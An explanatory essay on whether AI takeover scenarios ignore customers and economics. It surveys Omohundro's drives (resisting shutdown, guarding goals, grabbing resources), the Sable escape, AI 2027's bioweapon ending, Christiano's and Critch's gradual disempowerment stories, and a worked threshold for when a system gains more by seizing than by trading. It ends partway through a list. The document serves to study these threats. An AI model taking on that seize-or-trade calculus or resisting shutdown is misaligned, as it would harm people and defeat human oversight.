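# Do AI Risk Scenarios Neglect Human Demand and Economic Context?

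## The charge against AI risk scenarios, and the economics needed to judge it

AI risk scenarios describe how advanced artificial intelligence could kill people in large numbers or permanently take control of society away from them. Most start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work, or at least the cognitive work, that people can do. In many, the system is also misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The standard example is a machine whose only aim is to make paper clips, and which turns everything within reach, including people, into paper clips or equipment for making them. AI safety researchers treat this story as an exaggerated illustration of a real technical problem, which is that nobody knows how to give a very capable system exactly the aims one wants.

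Some economists and policy writers have a different complaint, which is that AI risk scenarios focus on supply (the research, the ever larger models, the system itself) and include little about demand. These critics ask who ordered the paper clips, who pays the electricity bill, and why the firm that owns the machine keeps it running once the orders stop. They argue that a writer who skips these questions easily ends up with AI systems doing things for their own sake in a world where human wants no longer count, and never has to explain when those wants stopped counting.

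### Who the economy is for

Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, makes a version of this complaint. He expects a "cyborg era" of perhaps ten to twenty years in which people and AI systems both contribute to most kinds of work. He thinks it would end only if AI were so far ahead that human helpers got in the way, computing power were abundant, no bottlenecks remained, and there were no demand for anything human. The result would be a closed AI economy, in which AI systems produce things without human workers. Even then, Krier writes, that economy "is not producing paper clips for their own enjoyment". In his example, people ask for an underwater theme park and AI systems build it, preferably with no people on the building site.

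Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, made a related claim in a talk at Harvard in November 2025. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Weyl thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which can all do things no individual can. In his view, when engineers separate digital systems from people, the systems become dangerous, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable, and useless, because they have no place in production.

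The two halves of Weyl's claim have opposite implications for the scenario. If isolated systems are useless, firms have little reason to build them, and the scenario's first step is unlikely to happen. If they are dangerous, anyone who builds one anyway faces a catastrophe, which is roughly what the scenario's author was warning about. Weyl's example for usefulness is kaizen, the Japanese practice of giving factory workers selected information about the whole production process so that they can improve their own step. This is decent evidence about factories with human workers, but it has much less bearing on a plant where AI systems perform every step, which is mostly what AGI scenarios are about.

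A milder, related charge concerns speed. The "AI as Normal Technology" school expects AI to spread through society much as earlier technologies did. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk from that school, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The speaker allows that a future discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves, could make the "normal technology" framework no longer useful, but maintains the claim about milestones even so. Because that claim is about the pace of change, a scenario set several decades from now can be fully consistent with it.

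Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Krier's account of the transition is unusually good. But he objects to the theme park, asking why anyone should expect humans to remain the beneficiaries. He argues that economists who discuss jobs after AGI rely on unstated "magic" that keeps the economy under human control, keeps humans alive, and preserves government and private property in roughly their present form. He expects that sufficiently capable AI, let loose in the economy, will take control of the future by default, and that quite likely everyone will die. He mostly asserts that forecast in this exchange, but a reader who rejects it still needs an answer to his question, because "the AI economy produces for people" describes an outcome without explaining what would bring it about.

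*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a possible answer, which is that if AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to humans. The essay adds that if AI systems do earn wages, the ease of making more computing power may drive those wages down to subsistence. If they earn more than that, humans can tax the income at over 50% and give the proceeds to people. The essay concedes that economic power would probably become very concentrated among humans, but denies that humans as a whole would lose it.

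This answer holds only if property titles can be enforced and taxes collected, so it doesn't settle Mowshowitz's question. But it does shift the dispute from demand to ownership. The defence of Krier's sentence depends on property rights, and on whether AI systems would keep respecting them when they no longer had to, even though the sentence itself sounds like a claim that production needs human customers.

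### The counter-charge: economists neglect AI

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argued in February 2026 that most economic modelling of the world after AGI is irrelevant or misleading. An economic model reduces a complicated reality to a few numbers and equations. The mathematics is usually right, but choosing what to keep is hard, and economists rely on habits they formed in an economy of humans. Some of the resulting assumptions are so basic that nobody writes them down.

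One assumption is that consumers are people. An AI system that owned capital and had goals of its own might also spend, and its spending might count as consumption. Another is that people's preferences are fairly stable and serve their own interests. Kulveit compares adults dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with her parents, who can change what she wants without coercion, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. Models also take property as given, but in practice a property right is often a row in a database, and its worth depends on a state that is willing and able to enforce it. Finally, models of competition depend on being able to count the participants, and it is unclear how many there are when a system can copy itself, merge with its copies or run as thousands of instances.

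In Kulveit's example, an analysis rests on ten assumptions, each capable of reversing the conclusion and each with a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

The 0.6% figure is an illustration that treats the ten assumptions as independent. If they were either all true or all false, the probability would be 60%. Kulveit thinks that in the worst cases the assumptions conflict with each other, which would push the probability below 0.6%. The figure is also the probability that the whole analysis holds, which can be lower than the probability that its conclusion is true, since a conclusion can be right for other reasons. The same calculation applies to catastrophe scenarios, so one that needs ten independent things to go wrong, each with a probability of 60%, also has a probability of 0.6%.

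A fair objection to Kulveit is that he gives few worked examples of a model whose conclusion fails. He names two targets, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Predictions of very fast growth, or of a falling labour share (the part of national income paid for human work), do not obviously fail once AI systems become consumers or start to influence human tastes. Predictions about who ends up well off are more vulnerable to these changes. One defence of Trammell is that he needs only a short disclaimer that engineers have solved alignment and that law and markets survive. But that does not specify whom the AI systems are aligned with. A rich philanthropist might, for example, endow a foundation, put AI systems in charge of it and give it the mission of advancing science. The systems would be doing as he asked, yet a growing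 block of capital might end up serving no living person's wants.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, puts the case more rudely, arguing that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about AGI. He has four complaints.

The first concerns the words "labour" and "capital". Economists class AI as capital, like an injection-moulding machine, because it isn't human. But the AGI Byrnes has in mind resembles labour in that it can found companies, do research and learn new skills.

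His second complaint is about equilibrium, the idea that a market settles at a price where supply matches demand. Extra workers do not make work worthless in the long run, because there is always more worth doing. Manufactured products get cheaper as more are made, because producers learn and scale up. He argues that AGI would have both properties. Making more of it would lower its cost, which would make more uses worthwhile, and those uses would require more AGI, so the price would never settle. Economists can reply that supply can match demand at every moment while quantities grow without limit, and that the need for electricity and chips would slow the loop. Byrnes accepts that the loop cannot run infinitely fast, but still expects growth far beyond anything in economic history.

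Byrnes also objects to using GDP to measure change, because a cheap technology could transform daily life while GDP barely moves if regulation keeps the rest of the economy expensive. His last complaint, which bears most directly on the charge against risk scenarios, is that textbooks prove trade is better than isolation but spend much less time on a third option, "killing people and taking their stuff", which can benefit the stronger party more than trade. A seller that can take what it wants no longer has to sell, so its customers lose their leverage over it.

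This describes fewer economists than Byrnes's tone suggests. Tyler Cowen, one of his named targets, has written that AI doesn't fit neatly under more labour, more capital or higher productivity, though it is some of each. In *Human Life in a Post AGI World*, Cowen also expects the lobbies, think tanks and charities around Washington to need rebuilding, so he is not predicting business as usual. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from the premise that computers can do all economically valuable work. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk, concludes that an economy could run perfectly well "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines". Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, begins with the critics' complaint that fears of malicious superintelligence have crowded out the political and economic risks. He then uses economics to describe an unlikely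 but disastrous outcome in which AGI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Byrnes objects to economists who offer conclusions about AGI without ever having considered it, but not to those who say openly that they do not expect it.

### The circular flow

The critics' question about customers comes from a standard picture in introductory economics, the circular flow. In a simple version, the economy has one household and one firm, and the household both works for the firm and owns it. Each year the firm pays the household $70 in wages and $30 in profit, so the labour share, the fraction of income paid as wages, is 70%. The household spends the whole $100 on the firm's goods, which gives the firm the revenue to pay the next year's wages and profit.

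If machines do all the work, and we ignore what they cost, wages fall to zero and profit rises to $100. The household loses its job, but it owns the firm, so it receives the $100 as profit. It still spends $100 and the firm still earns $100, so the money circulates as before.

Split the household in two and the result changes. One family works and owns nothing; the other owns the firm. Automation takes $70 from the workers and gives it to the owners. What happens to sales depends on each family's marginal propensity to consume, the part of an extra dollar of income that a person spends rather than saves. If the workers would have spent 90 cents of each of those dollars and the owners spend 50, household spending drops by $28. The owners may put their savings into more machines, and the firm that sells the machines has revenue from that, but it is not final demand, which is spending on goods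 and services for their own sake as opposed to spending on inputs used to make something else. (National accounts draw the line elsewhere and count new machines as final. The narrower meaning is the one at issue here.)

The household in the diagram need not be human. In *When AIs become consumers*, Rushkoff observes that companies today hardly need to care what species people are, as long as they produce value and then buy things. He imagines technology companies selling energy, memory and network access to AI systems instead.

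The reply that people will always have wages to spend usually relies on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other things to make it than other producers do, even if it is worse at making everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because each hour she spends typing takes an hour away from surgery. The Econlib article *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that much of the alarm about AI comes from comparing raw ability at each task instead of opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. The principle guarantees gains from trade, but not that wages will stay above any particular level, and Kulveit doubts that it helps much when the surgeon can copy herself. In *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, charlesd353 asks how people who own no capital will live if AI outcompetes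 their labour.

The comparison might not apply to some work at all. *What Will Remain for People to Do* describes "preference limits" to automation, which arise in tasks where people want the process to stay un-automated. This report calls work relational when its value to the buyer depends on a human doing it.

### Two questions in one charge

"The scenario neglects the economy" can mean that the scenario leaves the economy out, or that including it would change the outcome. Critics often show that the economy is missing and then assume that this changes the outcome.

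The paper-clip story leaves out the economy, but adding it doesn't necessarily change the ending. The developer could have investors, paying customers and a product people like, and the misaligned system could behave well for as long as it needs the revenue to buy more chips. It could then cause the same disaster, which the customers would have financed.

The missing economics does matter in a story where firms dismiss all their workers and keep making washing machines and package holidays for the mass market. The buyers have lost their wages, so the author has to give them another income, find the firms other buyers, or change the ending.

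Scenarios also differ in how badly they end for people. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but direct a shrinking share of the economy. For example, if total income grows from $100 to $1,000 while human income grows from $100 to $200, people are twice as rich, but the share of the economy they direct has fallen from all of it to a fifth. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs. An argument that human customers will still exist may rule out absolute disempowerment without ruling out the relative kind.

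For a scenario in hand, the charge comes down to these checks, in order:

- Does the scenario have customers, and does it need them?
- Does it start from market competition itself, as the gradual disempowerment argument does, in which ordinary commercial pressure pushes people aside without any machine revolt?
- Do customers shape what the AI systems pursue?
- Does human work keep its value?
- Does production need human buyers?
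- Do human owners stay in command?
- Could AI systems become the customers?

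## Check whether the scenario has customers, and whether it needs them

This check consists of five questions to put to the text of the scenario:

- Who paid to build the system?
- Who uses it?
- What does it sell, and to whom?
- Who could stop it by withdrawing money?
- At what point in the story do these people stop mattering, and what has changed by then?

The last question matters most. Investors who threaten to cut off funds have real power over a developer that still needs to buy chips, but very little over a system that already controls the chips, the electricity and the means of defending both. A scenario can have many paying customers at the start and not need them by the end, so a reader who checks only for the word "revenue" will misjudge it.

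### Buyers in four well-known texts

Nick Bostrom (2003) described the paperclip maximiser in two short passages of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In one, he lists ways machine minds might differ from human ones, and uses the maximiser to illustrate that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal. In the other, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns the Earth and then parts of space into paper-clip factories. Bostrom mentions no buyers, firms, budgets or prices in either passage.

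Customers do appear elsewhere in the same paper, where Bostrom warns that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves or "those who commissioned it". The customers would then get exactly what they ordered, but everyone else would lose out. The criticism that Bostrom neglects customers therefore applies more to the two famous passages than to the rest of the paper.

Bostrom's assumptions also explain why buyers play no part in the ending. He thinks AI might go from roughly human-level to superintelligent in days, and that the first superintelligence might be able to defeat any attempt to stop it. If both are true, customers have no time to cancel their orders and no way to enforce the cancellation. He describes the paper as a cartoonish sketch and doesn't argue for either assumption at length. A reader who rejects them has good reason to ask about the customers again.

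In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom has the machine manage production in a factory. A factory has an owner and normally has orders to fill, so the first three questions have at least implied answers. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), by the economist Joshua Gans, summarises Bostrom's reply to the obvious objection that the owner could ask for a fixed number of clips. If the owner asks for a million, the machine can never be completely certain that it has made them, because its count might be wrong, so it makes more to be safe. If he asks for exactly a million, it builds more and more computing equipment to check the count. Customers normally order a fixed quantity, so on this argument having a customer would not by itself limit production.

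In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) describes tendencies he expects in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example is a chess-playing robot. In a talk on the paper, he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and derives the tendencies from that definition. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will resist being switched off. It would also play less chess if its goal changed, so it will protect its goal. Space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal, so it will try to get more of them, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts in the process.

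Omohundro does not mention who bought the robot or who watches it play, but he does use a lot of economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without being better off. Rivals can profit from inconsistencies like this, so economic competition pushes agents towards consistent preferences. Other market participants therefore make the robot a better reasoner, but customers' purchases don't affect what it reasons about.

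A later text on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), lists ways to get resources that belong to others: "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Trade comes first, but a reader also needs to know when a system would prefer it to the other four. The argument also depends on the goal's time horizon. Katja Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a person who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess.

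Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Its central claim, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, is about what would happen if any company or group built superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Someone who thinks nobody would pay for such a system is disputing whether it will be built, and the claim about what would happen if it were built could still be true.

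The book also tells a story that begins inside a business. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model called Sable. Sable performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it has a use for all the hardware it can get. The book's online note *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* places the point of no return, in a sense, at the moment when Galvanic carries on despite the warning signs. Until then, the company's managers, and presumably its investors, could have stopped.

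Plenty of buying and selling continues after Sable escapes. Sable gets money, computers and human helpers, and later spreads a virus that causes cancers. The survivors then need AI to find treatments and to replace the workers who have died. Their demand for AI is very high, but it gives them no control, because the seller caused the need and they have no other supplier.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, has by far the most commerce of the four. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through successive models (Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on). Early on, OpenBrain sells AI agents as assistants and programmers, investors pay for ever larger data centres, and the stock market rises. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, mainly to concentrate on using it for AI research. In mid-2027 it sells the public a smaller version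 of Agent-3, and companies start replacing remote workers with it.

The scenario has customers, but they lose influence over the most advanced system quite early, because its main user is OpenBrain, the company that built it. Sales of older and smaller models still help fund the company. A customer who cancels in 2027 reduces OpenBrain's income, but he can't complain about the behaviour of a model he has never used. OpenBrain's managers and the American government hold the real power over that model.

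The scenario has two endings. In the darker one, misaligned AI persuades people to build a robot economy in special economic zones. Production soars, and governments pay generous benefits to people who lose their jobs. In 2030, when robots can do everything the AI needs, it kills people with biological weapons. Afterwards it keeps some engineered, human-like creatures in office-like surroundings, where they approve of whatever it does. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and fixes its models' aims, and a small group of people stays in charge.

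The scenario does account for customers. By 2030, the AI no longer needs them because it has its own factories and robots. One can still dispute how quickly this happens, or doubt that people would hand over so much to the AI.

### Two accounts that put the market first

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from what people use AI for. He describes AI as a growing collection of services, each developed for a task such as translating documents or designing engines. Developing new services is itself a task, so AI can take over more and more of it. Together, the services could eventually do anything people can do, including AI research, without any single system having long-term aims of its own. Drexler calls this model comprehensive AI services.

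The five questions are easy to answer in this model. Every service has users, and someone pays for it or stops paying. Fast self-improvement can also happen, but the improvements go into a common stock of tools and methods, and no single agent gets stronger by redesigning itself.

Drexler assumes that bounded services can match the performance of a unified agent, and that developers will mostly be content to build them. He accepts that people could also build agents, but expects that a world that already had plenty of advanced services would be better able to deal with them. His argument is about which systems people are likely to build and what those systems would face, so it doesn't show that a paperclip maximiser would be harmless if someone built one anyway. Companies now sell agents that work through long tasks with little supervision. Customers who want a whole project done, without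 having to choose and connect the services themselves, give developers a reason to build something closer to what Drexler thought unnecessary.

In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2022) argues that AI systems pose little threat of this kind as long as they are very smart, focused agents in very simple situations. He calls existential risk science fiction but thinks economists should do more work on it.

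Grace's argument covers more capable systems. She thinks people are powerful mainly because they can buy a share of what a whole society knows and makes, and that individual cleverness adds rather little. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A machine somewhat smarter than von Neumann would therefore do best by selling its work to everyone else, as a household does, and would gain little from amassing inventions for its own use. The proceeds would probably go to the machine's owners, because it doesn't need wages to motivate it. Customers might also prefer a less capable product that they trust.

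That would make it hard for an AI system to gather power gradually while behaving like a normal product. But Grace allows that AI systems might take power in the long run as they become more capable, and she considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though not overwhelmingly likely. Her argument is also about individual systems that are somewhat better than people, whereas a million copies working together might be closer to the Manhattan Project than to von Neumann.

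### Gans's paperclip maker that holds back

In a 2018 paper, the economist Gans formally models the paperclip story without asking who buys the clips. He borrows a model called the jungle economy, in which nobody has to trade because a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. He ranks people by strength from 0 to 1 and adds one AI that starts with no resources. If the AI is stronger than everyone and can always use more resources to make clips, it takes everything.

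He then asks how the AI could reach that position. Clips need metal, so a machine that knows only today's methods would leave most other resources alone. It has to learn to make clips from more kinds of material. It also starts with no strength and has to pay for it. If f(s) is what a person of strength s owns, and c(y) is the cost of reaching strength y, the AI chooses y to get as much as possible of

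∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y).

The integral adds up the belongings of everyone weaker than y. At each step, the AI compares what the next person owns with the extra cost of becoming strong enough to take it. If the next person's belongings are always worth more than that cost, the AI continues until it has robbed everyone. It must also pay for each step from what it already holds, so in Gans's model robbing the first person must cost it nothing.

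Up to this point, the model supports the catastrophe. Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs that have their own targeted goals, and only an AI that specialises in gaining power can gain it. The paperclip maker now has the same problem its human developers had, because a power-seeking assistant would become stronger than the paperclip maker and spend all resources on getting stronger still, leaving none for clips. The paperclip maker can make some clips without this assistant, so it never switches it on. It does employ research assistants, since they gain no power and it can withhold resources from them.

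If that is right, the paperclip maker can get resources only through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that its existence can't make people worse off. This conclusion is a little too strong, even within economics. If the paperclip maker buys a lot of steel, the owners of steel gain, but a family building a house has to pay more for steel.

The bigger weakness is the assumption about self-improvement, as Gans says himself. If the paperclip maker can learn to gain power while keeping its original goal, the argument fails and the catastrophe is possible again. It might, for example, run more copies of itself, all with the same goal. Gans also considers whether it could build an assistant whose goal is to hand over what it seizes. He replies that such an assistant would never be sure its job was done, so it would keep gathering power, much as Bostrom's machine keeps counting its million clips.

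Gans introduced the idea in a 2017 Digitopoly blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, and called it preliminary. The journal *AI & Society* published his paper in 2026. In a VoxEU column about the paper, *AI and the paperclip problem*, he concludes that the greater risk is a person who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power. In that scenario, the person is the AI's customer, and the AI does what they want.

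### When seizing beats trading

Leaving markets out of a scenario is harmless if the system can take what it wants by the time it turns on people. Whether taking is better for the system than trading depends on how likely it is to succeed, what it would gain from trade, and what it would lose in a fight.

Suppose a system could gain 100 by seizing what people own, or 10 by trading with them. An attempt at seizure costs 5 whether it works or not, and if it fails the system gets nothing, not even the trade. If the chance of success is p, seizure is worth 100p − 5 on average. It beats trade when 100p − 5 > 10, which means when p is above 15%. With S for the prize, T for the value of trade and C for the cost of conflict, the threshold is

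p > (T + C) / S.

At a 5% chance of success, seizure is worth nothing on average, so the system trades. At 20%, it is worth 15, so the system seizes. A system could therefore be an excellent supplier for years and stop being one when its chances improve, even though its goals haven't changed. In such a scenario, the customers stop mattering when p passes the threshold, and the author should be able to explain what raised p.

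The threshold moves a lot with the details:

- If people punish a failed attempt, for example by shutting the system down at a loss to it of 50, the condition becomes 100p − 5 − 50(1 − p) > 10. Seizure then pays only above about 43%.
- If the system expects its developers to replace it soon anyway, trade is worth nothing to it, and seizure pays above 5%.
- If the system's goal needs few resources, the 100 might be worth only 12 to it. Then 12p − 5 can't exceed 10, and seizure doesn't pay at any odds.

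The choice also depends on which gains repeat. Trade that brings 10 a year is worth 100 over ten years. If the system can seize only a one-time gain of 100, trade is worth just as much with no risk, so it never attacks. If it can seize land or sunlight that yields 100 every year, seizure is worth 1,000p − 5 against 100 from trade, and the threshold falls to 10.5%.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* considers a much more lopsided case, in which a person can make a hundred cat videos a day and the AI can make vastly more. It argues that even if the universe lasted only a day, the AI would try to take the person's resources with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. The AI would accept even worse odds if the future were longer or if it were more efficient.

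Grace replies that taking over the world would be extremely hard and take enormous resources. She gives her own wish for romance as an example. Owning the universe might help a little, she grants, but trying to get it would be an absurd way to find a partner. She also imagines AI systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. People end up buying far too much from Amazon, but murder never looks like the best strategy. In terms of the inequality, she expects p to be tiny and C enormous for most goals. She accepts that both could be more favourable to AI systems than to her, and says that how much more is an empirical question.

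### Whether gains from trade protect the weaker side

The usual economic reason for optimism is comparative advantage, which is why a surgeon can gain by hiring a typist who is slower than she is. Yudkowsky answered this in 2024 in *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes him as saying that the principle, which he calls Ricardo's Law, doesn't guarantee that horses will escape the glue factory once there are cars, or that Europeans will get richer by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

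The title refers to the sunlight that falls on Earth, less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence with a whole solar system to use still wouldn't leave this light to humanity. He compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77. That is about the same fraction of what Arnault has, and he won't hand it over just because he would hardly miss it. To get the $77 by trade, one has to offer him something he values more. Yudkowsky doubts that people on Earth could use that sunlight to make anything a superintelligence would value more than what it could make from the same light.

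The same point appears in a 2016 exchange on the economics site Econlib, in terms of opportunity cost. For a paperclip maximiser, keeping a person alive means forgoing the clips it could have made from that person's atoms.

Yudkowsky is right about the theorem of comparative advantage. It assumes that two parties each keep what they own and decide what to exchange, but doesn't explain why they keep it. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds, in a later comment by its author, that the stronger party could also force people to produce what it wants without paying them. How relevant this is to AI depends on how far ahead of people the systems get, which the theorem doesn't address.

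Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to property in another of their online notes, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*. They argue that even if many AI systems needed rules against stealing from each other, those rules could leave people out, just as a farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief among his neighbours. They also imagine a city where the law gives mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They say one can't predict how such a city will change, except that the mice won't stay in charge. The comparison is persuasive if people would be as helpless as mice, but it doesn't help to establish that they would be. Unlike the mice, people build the other party and can decide how much equipment to give it.

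Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein agree that misaligned AI and humanity could end up in a violent conflict, but think the law could make peace worthwhile. They think that by default, each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, even though fighting would do both great harm.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each side gets 3 if they leave each other alone. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

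Now suppose trade adds 3 to each side's gain from peace. Two peaceful sides get 6 each, while a lone attacker still gets 5, so peace is stable. War is still possible, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. With these numbers, a side will choose peace only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be peaceful.

AI systems can't count on those gains today, because people can break a promise to an AI system or confiscate whatever it earns. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the basic private-law rights that companies have to make contracts, own property, and sue over wrongs done to them. People and AI systems could then make many small deals, each risking little, and both sides would have more to lose from a fight. The forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that AI systems with legal freedoms might bargain openly about aims they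 would otherwise hide.

The proposal works only if people have something that AI systems value and can't get more easily by force, and if courts can hold the stronger party to its agreements. Both conditions are plausible for systems roughly as capable as people, but look doubtful for a superintelligence. If a lone attack brings 100 instead of 5, trade has to add more than 97 for peace to be stable. Salib and Goldstein say these rights are no panacea.

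I think the two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky is mostly writing about systems far more capable than people, while Salib and Goldstein's argument is strongest for the period before that. They do disagree about whether the earlier period would last long enough for the deals to matter, and whether people could use it to keep p low afterwards. A system that trades honestly before it far surpasses people may also be building up resources to use once it does.

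### Two common mistakes

One mistake is to treat a thought experiment about goals as a forecast. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips were chosen as an illustration because nobody is likely to implement such a goal and because it sounds harmless. Someone who responds by discussing the market for stationery is treating the illustration as a forecast, and so is a defender of the scenario who cites the paperclip maximizer as evidence of what a laboratory will actually produce. A quick test is to replace the clips with chess or a cure for cancer. If the argument works just as well, it doesn't depend on demand for clips. *AI 2027*, by contrast, gives dates, companies and sums of money, so it is fair to ask whether the sums make sense.

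The other mistake is to treat a missing market as a refutation. Critics usually make it by remarking that nobody would pay for such a thing and leaving it there. That can be a good objection to the start of a scenario, if no one has a reason to build the system. To object to the ending, a critic also has to show that the system still depends on revenue when it turns against people, or that trade is worth more to it than anything it could seize. Grace and Gans both attempt something like this, which makes their arguments much stronger than a complaint about missing buyers.

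The same standard applies to scenario writers. "It can simply take what it wants" answers a question about customers only if the scenario explains how the system became able to do that. Bostrom's 2003 paper relies on a very fast jump in intelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares on an escape, and *AI 2027* on robots and factories that people agree to build. A reader who finds none of these believable disagrees about capability, and adding customers to the story won't settle that. In scenarios driven by competition between firms, no machine seizes anything, so this reply isn't available and the harm has to come through the market.

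## Set out the scenarios that start from market competition

Some AI catastrophe scenarios give customers, investors and rival firms a large role, and in some of these no machine escapes from its owners. Firms adopt AI because it is cheaper or faster than people, their rivals copy them, and people gradually lose influence through decisions that made sense to those who made them. These scenarios do account for economics, though critics can argue that they get it wrong.

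### Profit as a stand-in for what people want

*What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whatever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

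Profit is a measurable stand-in for how much a firm does for its customers. Christiano expects that under enough optimisation, firms will come to profit mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. In his scenario, investors still own the shares, but advisers convince them that their money is having an effect when it isn't. People can correct the measures for a while, but eventually that job also becomes too complicated for them and goes to AI systems, which need a measurable target of their own.

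Christiano's other mechanism arises from training, in which developers keep whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake will also perform well, because performing well gains it more influence. Such systems would start by selling useful services and earning money for their owners. Once society depended so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover from a widespread failure, the systems would gain more from seizing control than from continuing to cooperate through trade, and they would have gained the power to seize it through the market.

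In the slow part of this story, people get richer for a while and disagree honestly about whether anything is wrong. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that the gentle language obscures the end state, in which AI systems control the armies. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the ending and that the slow part could be brief. He focuses on the slow part because he thinks it contains people's last chances to change the outcome.

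Shulman also doubts that the slow part is stable. He argues that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo the manipulation, and that people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose almost everything. This is a good objection, and it has little to do with consumer demand.

Christiano returned to reversibility in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. He imagines people delegating the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce could stop anyone who tried to take the work back.

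### Firms that trade with each other

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a "production web" of automated firms. It begins with software that helps managers run their companies and soon does nearly all of the managers' work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. Their trade covers materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, and eventually they can operate together without outside input. They replace almost all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms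 then have no more reason to appease anyone, and resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, gradually run out.

Human customers play a large part in this scenario. The firms sell them many goods at very low prices. This protects the firms, because courts applying competition law judge companies mainly by their effect on consumers and would struggle to find any harm.

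Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports on how the firms' spending benefits society, some countries relax the rules to attract business, and the stricter ones have to do the same or decline economically. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if someone wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. If he is right, making one company behave well won't change the outcome, so he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

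It is less clear why the firms would pursue production for its own sake. An AI system that faithfully served its shareholders would eventually pay them, and they would spend the money on things they wanted. Critch says only that the firms' true objectives are opaque and formed while developers were tuning the software for productive business practices.

Another possible answer is selection. Suppose two groups of automated firms start with $100 each and earn 10% a year. One pays half its earnings to people, who spend them, and the other reinvests everything. After 50 years the first group has about $1,150 and the second about $11,740, or 91% of the total. This result doesn't require any hostility to people, but it does require that the second group's owners never take their money out and that governments never tax it.

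Critch also explains little about the last step of his story, in which the farmland and oxygen run out. He gives it one sentence and doesn't say what the firms do with these resources.

### The six claims of "Gradual Disempowerment"

In January 2025 Kulveit, whose criticism of economic models appeared earlier, and five co-authors published a much fuller version of the argument. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make six claims:

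1. Economies, governments and cultures currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
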